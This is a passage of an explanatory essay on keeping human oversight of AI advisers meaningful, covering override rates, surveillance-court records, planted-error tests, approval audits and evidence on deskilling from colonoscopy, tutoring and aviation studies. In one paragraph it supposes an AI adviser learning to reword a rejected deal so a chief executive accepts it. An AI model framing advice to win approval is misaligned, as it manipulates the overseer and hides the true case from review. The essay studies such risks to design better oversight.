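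The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court provides the most disputed record. The government needs the court's approval for certain kinds of surveillance, such as wiretapping a suspected spy in the United States, and for most of the court's history its judges heard only the government's side. Between 1979 and 2012 the government reported about a dozen rejections in more than 30,000 applications, and critics called the court a rubber stamp. In 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told the Senate that the figures covered only final applications. Many applications had changed before that stage, and the government had dropped others after learning that a judge would probably refuse. Over three months that year, the court found that 24.4% of the matters before it had changed substantially because of its questions or actions.

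The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 gave the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a panel of outside lawyers, whom judges can ask to argue on new or important legal questions. The federal courts also began to publish fuller figures. For 2017 they reported 1,614 applications, of which the court modified 391, denied 50 in part and denied 26 completely. These figures can't show how much of the apparent change in the court is due to the lawyers, because they include changes and withdrawals that the old figures left out, and the lawyers took part in very few cases.

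In 2018, after hearing from outside lawyers, the court ruled that the FBI's rules for searching certain surveillance data were legally deficient. The government lost the main part of its appeal and changed the rules. By contrast, in 2016 and 2017 the court approved four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, without hearing from anyone on the other side. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. The judges had expertise, independence and complete power to refuse, but they lacked facts that the FBI had left out.

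The pump maker's board is in a similar position when it reads a single AI-written paper. It could send a proposal back with specific conditions, as the ethics boards do, and hear from someone who has full access to the files and argues the other side, as the surveillance court does. An opponent who saw only the applications in Carter Page's case could have done little, because the missing facts weren't in them.

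### What a low override rate can mean

Walton's letter gave one innocent explanation for a low override rate. Another is that the proposals are good. The worrying explanation is rubber-stamping, which can produce the same rate. Suppose the chief executives of three companies each receive 100 AI recommendations and reject two bad ones.

| Company | Bad recommendations in first draft | Corrected before submission | Rejected | Bad ones approved |
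|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good adviser | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Early corrections | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Rubber-stamping | 20 | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The override rate is 2% in every row. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor says this raises questions about whether officers were using their own judgment, but as with Ada at General Atlantic, we can't tell from the figure alone.

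The best result of a veto can be the corrections advisers make before they submit a proposal, since human advisers check their work harder for a principal who asks good questions, as Saunders argued. An AI that keeps a record of a chief executive's past decisions can also adapt to her. It might stop proposing the kind of deal she rejects, or learn to describe the same deal in a way she accepts. Her override rate would fall either way. The company can tell which happened only if it keeps the early drafts and the proposals that never reached her, and has someone compare them with what she approved.

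A target for the override rate would make matters worse. A chief executive who has to reject 5% of recommendations could easily meet the target by rejecting a few unimportant ones at the end of the year.

### Planting errors

A company can plant mistakes to measure whether its reviewers catch them. Airports do this with software that inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of luggage. The screener has to react as if the threat were real, and then learns immediately whether she caught it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends doing the same for other kinds of oversight because attention fades when real failures are rare.

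Planted errors can also expose failures in a whole institution. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office told Congress that its investigators had submitted a study of an invented surgical product to three commercial research ethics boards. Two rejected it and the third approved it. Three boards are too few to show how common the problem was, but the approval revealed a failure that might have gone unnoticed for years in ordinary paperwork.

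The pump maker's company secretary could change an assumption in an AI-written paper so that it contradicts a document in the files, and see whether the directors notice. With enough planted errors, she can also estimate how many real ones they miss. Suppose she plants ten errors over a year, and the directors catch six of them along with nine real mistakes. If they catch real mistakes at the same 60% rate, there were about 15, and the directors missed about six.

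Testing reviewers with planted errors works only if those errors are as hard to find as the real ones. A manager who wants a good result can plant a sum that doesn't add up, even though the AI's actual errors are plausible but wrong assumptions about customers. Reviewers can also raise their score by objecting to everything, so the company has to count how many sound papers they reject as well. If reviewers know that the test always takes place in March, they will read more carefully that month than they usually do.

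Boards make too few large decisions to measure reliably how often their directors catch planted errors. Directors who catch only 55% of such errors on average would still catch five out of five about one time in twenty. A board that considers three acquisitions a year can't plant twenty errors in them to get a more reliable result. It could practise on old deals or test the staff who review smaller purchases, but neither would show how the directors behave when $400 million is at stake.

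The secretary must also make sure nobody acts on a planted error. She should tell the directors in advance that tests will happen, leave a sealed note with the company's lawyer, and reveal each error before the vote. Some directors will still resent the tests, and a planted error in a paper for a live deal could confuse the discussion. When a deal is moving quickly, testing directors on past deals is probably better.

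### Auditing approvals as well as rejections

A company should audit a random sample of approvals as well as overrides. Companies naturally look at overrides because, unlike approvals, they start arguments. But if a chief executive approves 98% of recommendations, an audit of her rejections covers only 2% of her decisions and misses every bad deal she approved. Someone should judge each sampled approval again from the original documents, without seeing the AI's recommendation or her decision. If 5% of the approvals are bad, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one bad approval.

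After the Carter Page case, the inspector general checked the FBI's support for the facts in 29 other surveillance applications. The FBI couldn't find the supporting files for four of them, and the auditors found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in all of the other 25. The Justice Department later said that only two errors in the 29 applications were material and that neither invalidated the surveillance. The audit revealed careless record-keeping that wasn't apparent from the court's approvals, but the many errors didn't mean that the court should have refused the applications.

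That audit compared each application with its file, so it could easily miss important facts that the FBI left out of both. An audit at the pump maker would have the same weakness if the auditor only checked that every figure in the AI's paper appeared in the seller's documents. The auditor should also look for information the AI never received, perhaps by calling a few customers.

Sample audits take place after decisions are made, when harm may already have happened, and they don't help people whose cases aren't sampled. The EDPS therefore recommends samples that represent all affected groups, with more checks on risky or doubtful cases. The pump maker can audit a sample of its office leases, but someone should re-examine every large acquisition before the company signs.

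People being audited can influence the result if they choose the sample, tidy the files beforehand or pick a friendly auditor. An auditor who uses the same AI that wrote the recommendation may repeat its mistakes. Laux, whom EDPS cites, proposes fixed terms or rotation for supervisors so that they don't become too close to the people they check.

### Reasons for yes and reasons for no

If a company requires written reasons only for rejections, it makes approval easier, because a tired executive can approve with one click but has to write a page to refuse. US research ethics boards must give researchers written reasons for rejecting a study, which is fair to the researchers, but not for approving one.

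Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that reviewers justify important decisions in their own words. A reviewer who approves a decision should name the evidence that persuaded them and their biggest remaining doubt. "Strategically attractive" isn't a reason, because it would fit any acquisition. The chief executive might instead write that she is buying the rival because its two largest customers have signed for three years, and that she is still worried about the condition of one factory. The board can later check both statements.

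The evidence that writing down reasons improves decisions is weak. In the experiment described earlier, making people write a reply to a warning about a manipulative chatbot didn't detectably help them. Written reasons are more clearly useful as records, because they show a later auditor what the reviewer believed at the time.

Written justifications are also easy to fake, since an AI can produce a thoughtful one in seconds. The paperwork may make a careless approval look careful. Sahoo and colleagues call a similar problem "ethics laundering", in which a documented ethics review takes the place of changing the decision. The chair of the board could ask the chief executive to explain her reasons aloud without notes. He could also check the time stamps, but these are better evidence that an approval was rushed than that it was careful, because someone who expects the check can leave a document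 open without reading it.

### Finding out whether the overrides were right

A company rarely learns how a purchase it rejected would have turned out. If a pump maker decides not to buy a rival, the rival's later results don't settle the question, because the rival may fail under its existing owner where it would have succeeded under the pump maker, or succeed where it would have failed.

The company can still test the beliefs behind the veto. Suppose the AI predicted that the rival's largest customer would stay for at least two years, and the chief executive rejected the purchase because she expected the customer to leave. The company can probably find out who was right, even without buying the rival. Whenever she and the AI disagree, it should record a few such predictions and a date for checking each one. After thirty disagreements, the board would have useful evidence about whether to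 trust her objections on customers, factories or prices. The company should also check the predictions behind the deals she approved, so that it learns about the AI's mistakes that she accepted.

The score is easy to manipulate if she chooses the predictions afterwards. If a rejected company's sales fell for one year and then rose for four, she could claim success or failure depending on which date she picked. She could also escape a bad score by saying she had rejected the deal on principle. The company secretary should therefore record, at the time of the veto, whether she disputes the AI's forecast or is protecting a commitment such as the founder's promise about the plant.

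## Keeping the skill needed to disagree

A chief executive can become worse at vetoing bad acquisitions over the years, even if her company gives her the time, evidence and power to refuse them and audits what she approves. She learned to recognise bad acquisitions by valuing companies, visiting factories and sometimes misjudging customers. If an AI now does most of that work, she gets less practice, and the managers who might succeed her may never get any.

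The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies to AI agents her argument that the more a system does, the less prepared people are to step in when it fails. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and may lose the ability to notice what a contract has left out. A trainee who never wrote contracts would never have developed that ability, a problem that *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* calls "never-skilling".

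Lost skill is a different problem from the falling effort in the authority model. A chief executive who has become lazy can decide to work harder on a $400 million purchase, but if she has lost the skill to judge it, she can read every page and still miss what is wrong.

### A theory of managers' judgment

Dirk Lindebaum and three colleagues set out how this might happen in *A Process Model of Managerial Phronesis in the Age of Generative AI*, which the *Academy of Management Review* published online in August 2026. *Phronesis* is the ancient Greek word for practical wisdom. A manager with phronesis notices what matters in a situation and can judge what to do, mostly because of what she has learned from experience.

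In the model, a manager under heavy time pressure uses AI as a shortcut. She finishes sooner but doesn't question the people involved, hear from colleagues who disagree, or work out why the proposed action makes sense. If she does this repeatedly, she becomes less able to form her own view. Lindebaum and colleagues call this "epistemic de-skilling".

They think AI can also strengthen a manager's judgment if she knows she will have to explain and defend her decision. According to the University of Bath, where Lindebaum works, they argue that AI systems often can't properly explain their answers. A manager who has to justify the decision must therefore work out the reasons herself, so she tests the AI's assumptions and considers alternatives.

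The model is theoretical, and Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn*, points out that the researchers did not measure what happened to any managers. The hopeful half of the model also has a weakness, because if the AI gives fluent reasons, like those that swayed people at MIT Solve, a manager may see no gap to fill and simply repeat them to her board. Having to defend a decision probably helps only if the board asks for something the AI can't supply, such as what she learned from the rival's customers. Managers also often face deadlines and accountability at the same time. A chief executive with three weeks to bid for a company still has to defend the bid, and we don't know which pressure would have more effect.

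Surveys can't settle this. Nordqvist describes a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers, who gave 936 examples of using AI at work. They reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI, and more when they were more confident in themselves. That fits the model, but another possible explanation is that people trust AI most on easy tasks, which need little thought. *Is AI making your managers stupid?* (Wilson, 2026) describes another survey, in which 48% of executives ran at least 70% of their writing past an AI before sending it, compared with 30% of experienced staff who managed nobody. This shows that executives use AI a lot, but doesn't show that they have become worse at anything.

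### Doctors who worked without their AI

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI to mark possible growths on the screen. Each doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once introduced, the AI ran only on some days, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after they began to use it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without it in the three months after.

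The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, but the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Other differences between the patients could still explain some of it. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect what they find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors and AI, treats the result as a signal from a single study, not an established effect.

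The researchers told The Hospitalist that they saw "a genuine change in behavior", which may be a better description than lost skill. The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and three months seems a short time to forget much of it. They may instead have got used to the AI pointing things out and searched less actively without it. The researchers were surprised that the drop was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. But chance alone could produce that pattern, because a centre that has had an unusually good three months will usually do worse in the next three.

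Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied what happened after doctors stopped using AI altogether. Thirteen doctors in Norway did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide.

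| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI than before it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the drop among the Polish doctors may disappear once doctors stop using AI. But the AI had not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The less experienced doctors were also gaining practice during the study, which could have hidden a loss.

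A chief executive is more like the Polish doctors, because she keeps using the AI. Even if her judgment would recover a few months after she stopped, that wouldn't help her evaluate this week's recommendation.

### Lost skill or less effort?

Experiments with the general public and students can assign people to use AI at random, which makes its effect clearer. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) let some people use GPT-5 on a series of fraction problems or reading questions, then removed it without warning before the last three. In the larger of two experiments with fractions, people who had used the AI solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for people who had never had it. In reading, people who had used the AI answered 76% correctly, compared with 89% for those who had not.

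Participants could skip a question without penalty. In the reading experiment, people who had lost the AI skipped 8% of the questions, and the others skipped 1%. Even if they had answered all of those extra questions correctly, the gap in correct answers between the groups would have fallen only from 13 percentage points to 6, so skipping explains about half of it at most. The rest could come from careless answers rather than lost skill, since nobody earned more for being right. The people who lost the AI had probably missed the practice that the others got, or become less willing to work, rather than become worse readers in a quarter of an hour.

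In the same fractions experiment, people who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers solved 65% of the last problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people without the AI. This suggests that hints do less harm, but people chose how to use the AI. Those who said they had ignored it solved 89%, more than the group that never had it, so the more motivated people may have avoided asking for answers.

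Other studies tested people over longer periods. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial in which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues assigned about 1,000 high-school students to practise mathematics with or without GPT-4. The students with GPT-4 did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that a version designed to guide students largely avoided this harm. Wilson describes a similar pattern among more than 200 undergraduates at Middlebury College, who retook a test a week later without AI. Those who let AI write whole essays did worse than before, while those who asked it to explain ideas kept their high scores.

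These students failed to learn a new skill rather than losing an old one, and the chief executive's successors face the same danger. A study closer to her own task followed people for four weeks as they judged whether claims were true. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that talking to an AI improved their judgments while they had it, but their accuracy on new claims without it, tested immediately afterwards, fell from week to week. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) points out that the study had no comparison group, so the participants may just have got bored.

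To separate skill from effort, researchers could test people again a month later, without the AI and with good pay for right answers. If the AI users caught up with the others, they had only been trying less. If they stayed behind, they had lost some skill or never learned it. For now, there is good evidence that people learn less when an AI gives them the answers, and much weaker evidence that experts lose what they already know.

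### Why a sensible company might let the skill go

An organisation may let its staff's skill fade without being careless. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation in which staff and an automated checker both look for errors. The staff lose skill without practice, and practice costs money. When the checker improves, the staff's skill prevents fewer additional errors, so the organisation pays for less practice. The table shows results from a simulation in which the checker works for a long time and then fails.

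| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with checker | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Over the long run, including the failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the worst. But during failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other. An organisation that could be ruined by a single missed error may therefore prefer the worst checker, despite its higher average miss rate.

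In the simulation, staff recover because everyone knows that the checker has failed and retraining starts at once. When an AI adviser is confidently wrong about an acquisition, the pump maker gets no such warning and might approve several more deals on the same mistaken assumption before it finds out.

### Practising without the AI

Airlines have faced this problem for decades. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) noticed an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. US rules also require an airline pilot to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew a difficult approach by hand. In simulators, pilots who relied on automation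 kept their physical control of the aircraft better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires, which is a bad sign for executives because their work is almost entirely thinking.

Encouraging practice may not be enough. In 2016 government auditors found that the FAA was poorly placed to know how often pilots flew by hand. Nuclear reactor operators face stricter rules. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, and one who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning.

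The pump maker could similarly require its chief executive to decide some small purchases without AI. If she is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, deciding ten out of every 100 purchases alone would add two mistakes on average, compared with following the AI on all of them. Writing down her judgment before seeing the AI's answer gives her practice without those extra mistakes, as long as she works from the original documents. But she may try less hard if she knows the AI's answer is coming, so it makes sense for her to decide a few small purchases entirely alone.

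Large acquisitions are too rare and expensive to practise on, but the board can use old ones. The company secretary could give directors the file on a past deal as it stood on the day of the decision, ask them to decide, and tell them the same afternoon what happened. One result can still mislead them, because a sensible purchase may fail through bad luck, so they need to discuss the reasoning as well.

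*Rotation* gives more people a turn at working unaided, but it can leave each of them with too little practice. If ten managers share four unaided decisions a year, each gets one every two and a half years. The company would probably do better to keep three people in regular practice. Gan and Gan recommend judging rotation, exercises and training by whether people can still find errors without the AI, not by hours attended.

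Directors can also train on cases where the AI was wrong. General warnings seem too weak. In a trial cited by Sánchez, doctors trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice. *Verification Learning Theory* proposes teaching specific rules by having people judge a claim first and then explaining the right answer. For example, a trial in trained athletes can't show that a sports drink helps people who don't exercise regularly. Directors could learn from a similar case that the loyalty of a rival's large customers is weak evidence that its small ones are loyal. This proposal hasn't been tested with boards.

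Directors training to judge an AI's advice need to practise on its good recommendations as well as its mistakes, without knowing in advance which are which. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalyses an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente in which 289 medical students made simulated diagnoses with different kinds of AI support. Some learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right. Cabitza and Vicente concluded that the kind of support affected what students learned. But in the later unaided cases that the reanalysis uses, the right answer was always "positive", so a student who had only become more inclined to say "positive" would also have scored well. Directors who practise only on the AI's mistakes could likewise learn to object to everything.

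### Skills a principal can do without

This practice takes time, and some skills may no longer be worth it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that a person with AI is often more capable than before, and that much evidence from earlier technologies counts against the fear of deskilling. *Keeping an Eye on AI* calls for discussion of which abilities are worth investing in. Gan and Gan also accept that an organisation may need little or no human skill in reserve if it can safely delay the decision, use another good check or bring in an independent expert in time.

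This objection is right about much of what executives used to do. If the AI stops working, the chief executive can usually postpone an acquisition, so she doesn't need to be able to value a company by herself at short notice. A minister deciding whether to evacuate a town before a flood can't wait. The chief executive can also give up building spreadsheets, reading every contract and drafting board papers. But she still needs some skills to question the AI:

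- She needs a rough idea of the answer before she asks. If companies like the rival usually sell for about $400 million, she should notice a valuation of $800 million.
- She needs to know what would count as evidence. A seller's promise that a customer will stay is worth much less than a signed contract.
- She needs to be able to find out what the AI doesn't know, which means knowing customers and factory managers well enough that they will tell her bad news.
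- She needs to know which of her own judgments have tended to be right. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) warns that AI support can improve people's results while making them worse at judging their own accuracy.

Today's executives mostly learned how to question advice by doing the work they are now handing over to AI. Their successors may not be able to learn it any other way. Liu and colleagues make a similar argument about fractions, which pupils have to master before they can learn algebra, even though a calculator can do them perfectly well. Nobody has tested how many valuations future chief executives need to do by hand before they can question one produced by AI.

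Waiting to find out is risky, because a company can't recover this knowledge by switching the AI off. *AI Debris* (2026) warns that the company may by then lack skilled staff, and much of what its earlier staff knew was never written down. The pump maker could therefore have each future finance director value perhaps twenty companies early in their career, even though the AI would do it faster and better. They should attempt each valuation alone before asking the AI what they missed.
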